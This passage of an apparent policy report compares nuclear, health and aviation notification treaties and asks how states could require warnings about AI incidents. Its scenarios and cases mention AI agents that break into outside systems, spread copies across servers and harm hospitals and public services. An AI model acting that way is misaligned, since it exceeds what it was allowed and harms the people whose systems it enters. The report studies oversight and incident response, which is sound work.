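| 64 | The pharmacy system goes back online. | |
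| 72 | The appointment system follows. Police in C have still not seen the host's logs. | The formal request may take months, and B may refuse it if nobody committed a crime. |

If the developer had a duty desk that read messages within an hour, it would have seen the warning at hour 13 and stopped all three copies at hour 16, which is 18 hours earlier and before the second copy got in. If, an hour after that, it had also told C's CSIRT what it knew, the hospital would have had the list of credentials at hour 17 instead of hour 50, and C's officials would have had an innocent explanation before they began to suspect a state.

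A power to suspend the account would have stopped the first copy even sooner, at about hour 11. But it would not have affected the second copy, which ran on another company's servers, and it could have interrupted other work on the account, possibly including services that other hospitals use. The lack of a phone number therefore did more damage here than the lack of legal power. Legal power would have mattered more if the developer had read the warning and ignored it.

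### Exercises so far

Exercises have tested parts of this response, but apparently not all of it. The US cybersecurity agency held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024, in which participants talked through their decisions without touching live systems. The second simulated an incident in the financial sector and involved about 150 people from government and industry, including some from foreign governments. The agency used the results to write its 2025 playbook on sharing information about AI incidents. It did not publish measurements, such as how long it took to reach a developer or a foreign CSIRT, so outsiders cannot tell where the response was slow.

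In June 2022 the EU's cybersecurity agency ran a two-day exercise for more than 800 participants from 29 countries. The scenario included manipulated laboratory results, attacks on hospital networks and a threat to publish patients' records. It did not involve an AI agent, but one from a developer outside the EU could be added with little change if the developer took part.

Such an exercise could start with a single call to a developer's emergency number at three on a Sunday morning. The organizers would give an invented server address and ask who can stop the agent. They would record how long the company takes to answer, identify the agent and send the victim's CSIRT a usable warning. They could then repeat the call from a country with no frontier developer to see whether the company responds as quickly to a government it rarely deals with.

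## What binding notification treaties have achieved in nuclear safety, health and aviation

No treaty yet obliges a government to tell another country that an AI agent has broken into its systems. Treaties do require governments to give notice when a reactor leaks, a dangerous disease appears or an airliner crashes. These rules are legally binding, but none imposes a fine on a state that fails to notify. Their records therefore give some idea of what a duty to notify can achieve without penalties.

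### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government began evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat the following afternoon but told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometers away. Swedish officials worked out that the contamination had come from the Soviet Union and asked Moscow about it. At nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences.

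Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted two treaties at a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards. IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect a month later, on 27 October. It needed the consent of only three states, and a United Nations (1986) record shows that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the first day. Non-binding guidelines on notification and emergency assistance, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985, also helped by giving the negotiators a starting point.

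The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to "forthwith notify" the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that an accident may affect. The state must then send what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather that will carry it, with updates as the emergency develops. If an affected state asks for more information, the notifying state must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Each country also names a point of contact available at all times.

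The treaty requires a state to notify others only if radioactive material may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It sets no radiation level for deciding what counts as significant, so the country that had the accident first judges whether its neighbors need to know.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which seems broad enough to include a reactor on a warship. The convention is often described as leaving out military accidents, but that is only partly right. Its list of covered facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. States "may" notify others about accidents outside the treaty's scope, and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have said they would do so for accidents with weapons.

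The treaty has no sanctions. States that disagree about it must first negotiate, and after a year either side can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of both arbitration and the Court when it joins.

The best-known test came in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami disabled the reactors at Fukushima. Japan gave the IAEA information on the first day, but further details came so slowly that the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for more and flew to Tokyo within a week. In April the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea. South Korea complained that nobody had warned it beforehand, while Japan maintained that it had broken no international duty. Both positions were defensible because the treaty is vague about when a state must notify others.

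Fukushima is weak evidence that the treaty made Japan more open, because television was showing the plant to the whole world. No government reported an accident after a less visible release in 2017, even when the IAEA asked governments whether they knew the source. Monitoring stations across Europe had detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The levels over most of Europe were too low to endanger health, so it is unclear whether the treaty required anyone to notify.

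The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lets a state ask others for help. A government that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help, but has no duty to provide help. Brazil used the treaty in 1987, after scrap collectors in Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy source and four people died. Japan relied mostly on direct arrangements with other governments in 2011. The treaty may matter most to countries without the specialists or equipment to handle an accident on their own.

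The European Community adopted a stricter rule for its members in 1987. A member must notify the others when it decides on widespread measures to protect its public from radiation. This is a better trigger because it is hard to dispute whether a measure such as an evacuation has begun. Under such a rule, the Soviet Union would have had to disclose the Chernobyl accident when it evacuated Pripyat, about 31 hours earlier than it did.

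### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries (WHO, *International Health Regulations*). A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, and must then keep sending information such as laboratory results and case numbers. Hamblion (2023), in *IHR Operational Processes*, counts 4,861 events reported to WHO between 2007 and 2022, or about 300 a year. WHO declared seven international emergencies over the same period.

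That count suggests that countries use the system routinely, but it can't show how many events they kept quiet about. The drafters of the current rules, which governments adopted in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, assumed that some would. SARS had spread in southern China for about three months before the Chinese authorities reported it to WHO in February 2003. Under the older rules, WHO depended on governments' own notifications. Now it can question a silent government on the basis of other evidence:

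1. WHO learns of a possible outbreak from a news report, another country or some other unofficial source.
2. It asks the government concerned to confirm or correct the information.
3. The government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide what it knows.
4. WHO offers to help assess the danger.
5. If the government refuses and the danger is serious enough, WHO should tell other countries what it has learned.

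A state that receives an infected traveler from abroad should inform WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, so WHO can learn of an outbreak from a country that has no reason to hide it.

The procedure worked in the first days of COVID-19, though late. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the Wuhan health authorities' website. WHO asked the Chinese government about it on 1 January and received information on 3 January, about a day past the 24-hour deadline. Such delays seem common. According to Hamblion, 66% of replies to WHO's requests in 2022 came in "24-48hrs". If this means after the first 24 hours, most replies were up to a day late.

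Some of the longest delays happen before a government has detected anything to report. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until the following March, when Guinea notified WHO. According to the encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations*, seven major reviews of the epidemic blamed much of the slow response on poor compliance with the Regulations, which require countries to be able to detect outbreaks as well as report them. The reviews agreed that countries' own assessments of their readiness were inadequate.

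Outbreak reporting has become faster, but it is unclear how much the treaty contributed. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) analyzed WHO's public outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009. The typical time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the time to public communication fell from about 40 days to 19. The treaty's current rules took effect only in 2007, near the end of that period, and the spread of internet access throughout the period may also have sped up reporting.

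### Fear of travel and trade restrictions

A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and exports within days, which could discourage other governments from reporting. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and Britain, the United States and many EU countries soon restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African foreign ministry complained that these countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing.

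Some statistical evidence suggests that such incentives matter. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. In 1988, after an outbreak linked to the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, vaccination requirements for pilgrims became stricter, and fewer countries then reported cases. After 1996, a new international mechanism supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting rose among countries that had previously reported none. Both changes were in the expected direction, but the study is observational, so other changes in those years may explain part of the pattern. Travel requirements for one disease are also milder than a general travel ban.

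The Regulations are meant to limit overreaction. A country that significantly disrupts travel or trade beyond WHO's advice must give WHO its scientific reasons and inform it of the measures within 48 hours of introducing them. Dozens of countries nevertheless went beyond WHO's advice during the Ebola epidemic. If nobody enforces these rules, governments have less reason to meet their own duty to report early.

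Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 change this only slightly. The text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) lets WHO's director-general help arrange talks between a country that imposes restrictions and a country harmed by them. A government that lacks the facts to decide whether it must notify now "should", rather than "may", keep WHO advised. WHO likewise "should", rather than "may", warn others about an uncooperative country, but only when the size of the risk justifies it.

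Negotiators rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the level of an international emergency. They created a committee to oversee implementation, but it has to be "non-adversarial, non-punitive". The United States and the EU had wanted something closer to a compliance body. WHO said in a statement carried by the Ugandan newspaper New Vision that it has no authority to compel countries to act.

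Even these modest changes applied to only 182 of the 196 countries, according to WHO. Eleven had rejected them, including the United States, Canada and Germany. Several of the eleven said they first needed approval from parliament and expected to join later. Another three had objected to an earlier change in the timetable for amendments, so the new text would bind them only from September 2026.

### Air accidents

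Aviation's rules, set out in Annex 13 of the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, go beyond notification and also settle who investigates. The country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries where it was registered, operated, designed and manufactured "with a minimum of delay". For all but the smallest aircraft, it must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The duty covers serious incidents as well as accidents, so a near-collision can trigger it even if nobody is hurt.

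The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation, but each of the four countries on the notification list is entitled to send an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. Manufacturers and airlines can take part as advisers to these representatives. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights. The investigators should publish a final report within 12 months if possible, and the countries that took part can comment on the draft.

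The crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 shows why this matters for a product that one country makes and another uses. The aircraft, an American-made Boeing 737 MAX, fell into the sea off Indonesia and killed 189 people. An Indonesian agency with no authority over Boeing led the investigation, with help from the company and American investigators. It issued a preliminary report after a month. In its final report, published within a year of the crash, it criticized the design of software that had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

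The same case also shows that a warning does little if nobody acts on it. US authorities told airlines about the danger within ten days of the crash, but the planes kept flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. The two accidents killed 346 people. US investigators had access to the evidence from the Ethiopian crash, which allowed them to comment on it in substance. They later objected that the final report had left out their comments, and they published the comments themselves.

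Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate airlines. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that this independence, along with the chance to see information about the accident, has made companies more willing to take part in investigations. They reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries and found that few combine learning with punishment, because the two aims call for different designs.

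Publication is the weakest part of the record. In 2023 the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, said that only 96 of 214 accident investigations over the previous five years had met the convention's reporting requirements, and that only 31 reports had come out within a year. It later said that reports had been published for 57% of accidents from 2018 to 2023. Some recent investigations were still running when it counted, and its members want quick lessons from accidents, but the shortfall is too large for these factors to explain fully.

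Accident investigations are most vulnerable when their findings may embarrass the state. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people, and denied it for three days while videos and foreign intelligence pointed to a missile. The flight recorders did not reach a French laboratory that could read them until July. China had not published a final report more than three years after a China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022, although American investigators had taken part in the investigation. ICAO audits how well countries oversee aviation, and the United States and the EU restrict airlines from countries whose oversight they consider inadequate. These measures pressure weak aviation authorities but are poorly suited to making a powerful government publish a particular report.

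| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Air accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Notify, then send data that helps others protect themselves | Notify, send updates and answer WHO's questions | Notify, investigate and publish |
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | A possible international emergency | An accident or serious near miss |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours from assessment | Minimum delay; final report in 12 months if possible |
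| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO | States of registry, operator, design and manufacture; usually ICAO |
| Enforcement | Arbitration or court, with an opt-out | No power to compel | Audits, and restrictions on airlines by other states |
| Record | Few real tests, and an unexplained release in 2017 | About 300 events a year, with serious delays in some large outbreaks | Crashes are hard to hide, but many final reports are late or missing |

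### Visibility from outside

A government that hides a nuclear accident, an outbreak or a plane crash risks being found out by its neighbors, perhaps within days, because radioactive dust drifts over borders, infected travelers fall ill abroad, and relatives notice when a plane doesn't arrive. That risk partly takes the place of penalties, and it is probably a large part of why these treaties work.

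Outsiders can detect only some AI incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruder in July, but Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only through OpenAI's email. If someone copies a model's weights, the only trace may be in the developer's own logs. An AI treaty would therefore be weakest for thefts of dangerous models, where early warning may matter most and other countries cannot tell when a government fails to report.

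Combining reports from several sources can give a fuller picture of incidents. The longer 2025 version of the paper by Wei and Heim cites a study that estimated official reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff reported collisions that nobody else had and added details to known ones. Victims, hosting companies, testing contractors and employees could do the same for AI incidents, but they would still miss an incident that left traces only inside the developer.

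### The domestic duty underneath

Reactor operators and airlines generally need a license, and the regulator that issued it can demand records, inspect equipment and revoke the license. Airliners also have to carry flight recorders. The treaties build on this domestic supervision and would achieve much less without it.

The health rules suggest that licensing is not strictly necessary. Disease outbreaks have no licensed operator, but most countries require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to the authorities, so the government can still learn of an outbreak. Frontier AI developers mostly need no license, and US reporting laws probably miss most of the break-ins of 2026, so an AI treaty would have much less to build on.

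Ortega's proposed incident regime would fill part of this gap. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim in it might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. Any later event that weakens a claim would count as an incident the developer must report. Like licensing, this would usefully settle in advance what counts as abnormal.

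Ortega justifies the design by arguing that nuclear power, aviation, dangerous biological research and frontier AI could each cause thousands of deaths in a short time, so rules from the first three are good templates for AI. The comparison supports taking AI incidents seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the same rules would work, because incidents with similar death tolls can differ in how easy they are to detect and in what powers regulators have to deal with them.

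### What could transfer to AI

Some treaty features need almost no preconditions and would be as useful for AI as for radiation: contact points that are always available, a minimum content for messages, a duty to send updates and an obligation to answer the victim's questions. A low threshold for entry into force would also transfer, so three willing states could start an AI notification treaty without waiting for the United States or China, though it would have little effect on incidents that begin in countries outside it. The IAEA's experience is also a reason to write non-binding guidelines now, while there is time to negotiate the wording.

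For some incidents, a developer's own protective measures could trigger the duty to report. A developer that halts tests because its agents may have reached outside systems clearly considers the matter serious. Anthropic did this on 23 July and told the organizations it could reach on 27 July, so this trigger would have started the reporting period four days earlier. It would not have helped with Medicare unless OpenAI took a similar step in August, and none is publicly known. A company might also delay a sensible precaution to avoid starting the reporting period. The trigger should therefore supplement a duty to report unauthorized entry.

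WHO's power to question a state about an event it has not reported may be the most valuable feature to copy. If an international body had asked the United States on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced its break-in, whether any American developer recognized the traffic, a prompt inquiry would have given OpenAI a reason to search its logs three days before its own alert. The method works best when an outsider has noticed something. It needs a national authority that can make companies answer and an international body to send the questions, though a small secretariat could begin with one analyst on duty and a list of contacts.

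Aviation's right to take part would need some changes to work for AI incidents. The country that leads a crash investigation usually has the wreckage, but after an AI break-in the victim's country has traces of the entry, while the developer's logs and the model itself may be on another continent. Giving Australia the lead in the Medicare case would have achieved little unless the United States also had a duty to obtain and hand over OpenAI's records. If the developer's country led instead, the victim's country would need a right to see the evidence, question the developer's staff and publish a dissent. Either arrangement would also have to protect customer data and details of unpatched flaws, which is harder with AI logs than with wreckage.

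Separating investigation from blame depends more heavily on conditions that AI lacks. Air accident investigators don't need to punish anyone because regulators can ground aircraft and courts can award damages. After an AI break-in that causes no recognized harm, no other body may be able to impose consequences. A no-blame investigation would then be the only official response, and it might put little pressure on a careless developer. Governments should give another body the power to order repairs before they promise no-blame investigations.

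An AI treaty would also need to deal with the equivalent of a travel ban. A government that reports an escaped agent may expect other countries to block the developer's products, and if the developer is a national champion, officials will be tempted to delay the report. States could agree to give reasons for any such restriction within 48 hours and to lift it once the developer has fixed the fault. Many countries ignored a similar promise in the health rules, so it would be unwise to rely on this one. The meningitis study suggests that offering practical help may do more to encourage reports, though help would matter less to the United States, which has most of the experts, than it did to countries that needed vaccines.

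## Choosing between capacity-building and binding obligations

A government that wants earlier warnings about AI incidents has limited money and diplomatic time. It can spend them on capacity-building, which gives states and organizations the staff, tools, training and procedures to handle incidents, or on negotiating binding obligations, which legally require reporting. Most governments will do some of both, but the order still matters because either one does little without companies that report incidents and staff who can read an AI agent's logs.

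### Capacity first

The case for starting with capacity has three premises:

1. A state cannot notify others about an incident it has not detected.
2. Voluntary schemes can start at once and can include rivals.
3. Rules that governments write early may fix bad definitions in law.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it matters whose capacity is missing. When an agent escapes from an American laboratory, the best evidence is in the developer's logs, and the developer has the resources to search them. The victim's government is often worse equipped. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that about two-thirds of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only around 40% had similarly stable arrangements for responding to incidents and recovering from them. High-income countries did much better than the rest. The sample included only three poorer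 countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), so it is weak evidence about the countries where capacity is probably lowest.

On the second premise, War on the Rocks explains that rivals struggle to agree on binding limits for AI because cheating is hard to detect, neither side wants to disclose its capabilities, and nobody knows how much military advantage the technology will bring. A duty to notify wouldn't limit what anyone can build, so it should be easier to negotiate than arms control, though rivals would still be reluctant to disclose their capabilities. Voluntary arrangements attract participants quickly, as the US–China channel and the Paris declaration showed within a few months of each other. But neither has published a contact point or a clear trigger, so quick agreement doesn't guarantee that an arrangement will soon be working.

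The worry about bad definitions is justified. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the norms now taking shape will be hard to revise, and New York and Illinois have already copied California's narrow definition of an incident. But the remedy doesn't have to involve waiting, because the definition of an AI incident would fit well in a technical annex to a treaty. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes treaties with such annexes, which the parties can change by a vote without ratifying the whole treaty again.

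Even if all three premises are true, they support building capacity now but do not show that governments should delay legal duties until that capacity is built.

### Obligations first

The opposing case also has three premises:

1. Companies and states stay silent when disclosure is costly.
2. Voluntary promises fail in the cases that matter most.
3. A legal duty creates the budget for capacity.

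Ordinary cyberattacks provide good evidence for the first premise. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that US companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after a disclosed attack and about 3.6% in the month when a withheld one came to light. This suggests that companies were hiding the more serious attacks, although part of the larger fall may have been investors' reaction to the concealment. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue that telecom operators are similarly reluctant to disclose AI failures because they fear for their reputations and commercial secrets.

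Companies may delay reporting an incident for reasons other than self-interest. OpenAI said it waited a month to warn Services Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts. A reporting deadline would have helped in that case too, whatever the company's motive.

The second premise shows that voluntary promises are weak, but it does not show that a treaty would be strong. A promise to share news is easy to keep if the news is harmless or about to come out anyway, and very hard to keep if a national champion has lost its best model and nobody else knows. Binding treaties also have a poor record in cases like that. No government admitted to the ruthenium release of 2017, despite the nuclear notification treaty.

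Whether a duty gets funded depends on who pays for it. New York and Illinois can charge large developers for administering their laws. A treaty has no such source of income. A poor country's finance ministry may not fund a new international duty, especially if the country has never had an AI incident that it knows of.

### Why states break treaties

The disagreement about what to do first is partly about why states fail to keep their promises. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally intend to comply with their treaties. They concede that nobody can prove this statistically, but defend it as the more useful assumption for improving compliance. They argue that officials follow existing rules because constantly recalculating the national interest takes time and money, and because governments rarely sign treaties that go against their interests. In their view, when states do fall short,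 the usual reasons are ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take.

Capacity matters most when a treaty requires a government to control private companies. Chayes and Chayes give the example of Iraq's nuclear weapons program, which bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, among others, although those governments were probably as willing and able as any to control such exports. An AI notification treaty would raise the same problem, because the state would promise to report incidents but a private developer would have most of the information.

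Chayes and Chayes's best evidence about reporting comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of the main chemicals they used. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the technical knowledge to collect the data. The treaty's members responded by helping them, with some success. Chayes and Chayes also say that states often tolerate missing reports when reporting is a side issue, but not when a treaty depends on it. In an AI notification treaty, reports would be the main thing each state gets from the others, so members would have good reason to pursue a missing one.

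Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only mean that states sign easy treaties. A school orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it plays simple pieces. Whether a treaty achieved anything depends on how far it made states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call this the depth of cooperation.

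In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs again for a while. A threat of two periods of punishment is enough to protect a 5% reduction. Even a threat of permanent punishment can protect a reduction of no more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the agreement. The exact figures depend on the values chosen for the example, but the general result, that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, is plausible.

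Both sides cite the Montreal Protocol as support. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the reduction in emissions came before ratification, and cite research suggesting that the treaty mainly recorded cuts polluters were already prepared to make. That does not refute the evidence about reporting, since countries that wanted to comply with an easy treaty still couldn't produce the data. But incapacity does not explain every failure to comply. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave countries enough time, and statistical tests found no positive effect of political capacity on compliance.

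A duty to report AI incidents is more demanding when outsiders don't already know about the incident. A company gives up little by confirming a break-in that the victim has already traced to it, but much more by reporting a theft of model weights that only its own staff know about. A treaty could therefore have an excellent compliance record while the most dangerous thefts go unreported.

The regulation of oil tankers suggests a partial way around this problem. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and tankers routinely exceeded the limit several times over. New rules then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues attribute much of the change to enforcement, because a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000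 a day. The new rules were also much easier to check, since an inspector can see a tank in port but not a discharge in mid-ocean.

Regulators could take the same approach to AI. They cannot see an unreported theft, but they can check whether a developer keeps logs, runs an emergency desk and requires its testing contractors to report break-ins. They could also keep a company's products off the market until it does these things. Such a rule would not force developers to disclose incidents, but it would make incidents harder to overlook or hide.

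Governments can also choose something between a strict treaty and a loose declaration. Lawyers call an agreement "hard" law when it is legally binding, is precise, and gives an outside body the power to interpret and apply it. Negotiators can soften any of these three features separately. Softer agreements are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty and leave room for uncertainty. For example, a treaty could legally require states to warn the victim of an intrusion, but leave the details to an annex and have no court.

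### Two illustrative models

Two small calculations show how capacity and obligations interact. All the numbers are invented.

The first model follows an incident from the company to the affected country. Someone has to detect the incident, the company has to report it to its own government, and that government has to notify the other country. If each step succeeds for a certain share of incidents, the share that reaches the other country is:

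detection × reporting × onward notification

| | Detection | Reporting | Onward notification | Share that reaches the other country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Better reporting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Better detection | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Both, with better onward notification | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 57.6% |

Better reporting alone adds 7.5 percentage points, and better detection alone adds 9. Together they add 21, because a duty to report yields more reports when companies detect more incidents. The last row shows how much the share depends on the receiving government. If that government passes on only half of the reports it receives, the share cannot exceed 50%, however well companies detect and report incidents.

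The model assumes that the three steps are independent, but they may not be. A company that must report every incident it finds may search less hard for them. If a reporting duty lowered detection from 0.5 to 0.33, the whole gain from better reporting would disappear. The model also leaves out false alarms, the cost of each improvement and incidents that victims discover themselves. It counts a theft of weights the same as a minor intrusion, and a warning after 84 days the same as one within an hour.

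The second model concerns a company deciding whether to report. Let *B* be the help it gains by reporting, *p* the chance that someone discovers its silence, *F* the penalty if they do, and *C* the cost of disclosure. The company reports if:

*B* + *pF* > *C*

With *B* = 2, *F* = 20 and *C* = 10, the company reports only if *p* is above 0.4. If better help raises *B* to 5, the threshold falls to 0.25. If the government also promises lighter treatment for companies that report promptly, and this lowers *C* to 6, the threshold falls to 0.05. If there is no penalty, *F* is zero, and the company reports only if the help is worth more than the cost of disclosure.

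Capacity raises two terms in this inequality: *B*, because a skilled CSIRT or AI security institute has more to offer, and *p*, because skilled outsiders are more likely to notice what a company has hidden. Penalties alone work badly for secret events. If the chance of discovering a hidden theft is only 0.1, and *B* and *C* keep their original values, the penalty has to exceed 80, four times the original figure. The fines in New York and Illinois are so small for the largest developers that most of *F* would have to come from lost trust and lost contracts.

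The model leaves out conscience, disagreements inside the company and doubt about whether an event is reportable. It also treats *p* as fixed, although evidence often emerges over time. It applies only to incidents the company has already found, so it cannot show whether a penalty would discourage companies from searching their records.

### Health deadlines, response teams and breach laws

The International Health Regulations are the best test of whether a binding obligation leads countries to build capacity. They gave every country five years from June 2007 to build basic systems for detecting and handling outbreaks. In 2012, more than half of the countries asked for an extension. When that extension ran out in 2014, 64 countries said they had met the standard, 81 asked for two more years and 48 had not reported their status to WHO. The Regulations provided no dedicated fund, and governments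 did not add a mechanism to coordinate funding until the amendments that took effect in 2025.

The duty still did some good, because it gave countries a common list of capacities to build and their failure to meet the deadlines was public. In 2016 WHO began to arrange voluntary assessments by outside experts. More than 100 countries have taken part, and the results give donors a better idea of where to spend money than a government's description of itself. High scores do not guarantee a good response. A 2019 index of health security ranked the United States first in the world, but the country responded poorly to COVID-19 a few months later.

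The EU had more success with a binding duty to build cybersecurity teams. A 2016 directive required each member state to designate a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), and all of them now have one. Seventeen members missed the 2018 deadline for putting the directive fully into national law, so the European Commission began legal proceedings against them. Few other international bodies can take such action against their members, and most EU members are rich enough to pay for a CSIRT once the law requires it.

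Elsewhere, response teams have spread mainly through encouragement and aid. Agarwal and Nene mention resolutions in which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, encouraged countries to set up national teams and share information across borders. The ITU counted 139 countries with an active team in 2024, up from 109 in 2021. This is fast growth for a voluntary effort, but nobody knows how many of these countries would have set up a team without encouragement or aid.

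The number of national CSIRTs is a poor measure of their quality. Costa Rica created one in 2012, but ransomware still crippled government systems there in 2022 and led the president to declare an emergency. The United States promised $25 million in cybersecurity aid the following year. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest judging capacity programs by whether people use, maintain and update the tools, and they recommend materials in local languages and long-term technical support. A simpler test would be for a donor to phone the new team at night, a year after the training ends, to check that someone answers.

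Breach-notification laws provide the clearest comparison between voluntary and mandatory reporting. Australia made companies report serious breaches of personal data from February 2018. In the year from April 2018 the regulator received 964 notifications, about eight times as many as in the last year of the voluntary scheme. Breaches may have become more common, but they are very unlikely to have increased eightfold in a year, so most of the rise probably came from the obligation to report.

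A broad reporting duty can burden a regulator with many cases that require no further action from the organization. In Britain, reports of data breaches rose from about 3,300 to about 14,000 in the first year of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulator closed roughly 12,000 cases, and only about 17.5% of them required the organization to do anything further. Reports like these could overwhelm an AI authority with a small staff, which is a good argument for limiting the duty to specific incidents such as unauthorized entry or stolen model weights.

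More reports do not automatically reduce harm. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues compared US states before and after they adopted breach-notification laws and found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%, a useful but modest effect. People who learn that criminals have their data have limited ways to respond. A hospital that learns which of its passwords an AI agent has taken can do more, so the benefit might be larger for AI incidents, but nobody has measured it.

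### What governments and companies say they want

On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report. He also said that the technology had some negative aspects that people needed to be careful with. He objected to rules that would control or stifle AI, and a duty to send warnings would not necessarily do either. Still, his officials seem unlikely to propose a treaty soon after that speech.

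Xi Jinping's call at the same summit for joint work on security risks was friendlier to cooperation, but he did not offer to accept a binding duty. China has put more effort into capacity-building, and in 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject that more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which the China-based World Internet Conference published, takes a similar approach, recommending making existing rules work together while different systems of governance coexist. The report states that it does not represent the position of any country.

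The EU prefers binding law, at least for companies that operate in its market. In 2024 it also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the convention does not require its parties to notify other states of a security incident, and the EU's AI Act does not entitle countries outside the EU to a warning.

Australia has moved toward binding obligations since the Medicare breach. Its government has promised mandatory reporting, and its prime minister endorsed the September call for control of frontier AI. Australia has good reason to want both, because it is more likely to be a victim of incidents than a source of them.

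Developing countries have no single position. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa also endorsed the September call, and many developing countries co-sponsored the Chinese resolution on capacity-building. Agarwal and Nene, who work at Indian government bodies but do not speak for India, want mandatory reporting of high-risk AI failures in telecommunications. They would add the requirement to existing telecom law and have an existing agency handle the reports. This would be a practical model for countries that cannot afford a new regulator, although Agarwal and Nene's definition of a failure is much broader than a security incident because it includes biased or unpredictable AI decisions.

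The big AI companies support capacity-building and accept some obligations. The Frontier Model Forum says governments should develop response capacity "in parallel with reporting obligations" and wants companies to have a say in the definitions. OpenAI asks governments to strengthen existing channels, coordinate incident response around the world and fund essential services that lack the staff or budget to defend themselves. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* quotes an earlier OpenAI plan to "plug into the structures that government already uses". OpenAI's requests mainly concern attackers who use AI, not its own agents. Taxpayers would also bear much of the cost, which gives a developer a reason to favor these measures.

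In these positions, no major power offers to accept a binding duty to warn other states. Domestic rules and practical help have much wider support, and most realistic designs start with them.

### Mixed designs

| Design | What is binding | What is voluntary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National duties with voluntary exchange between states | Companies report to their own government | Governments decide whether to warn each other | A government can keep a report to itself |
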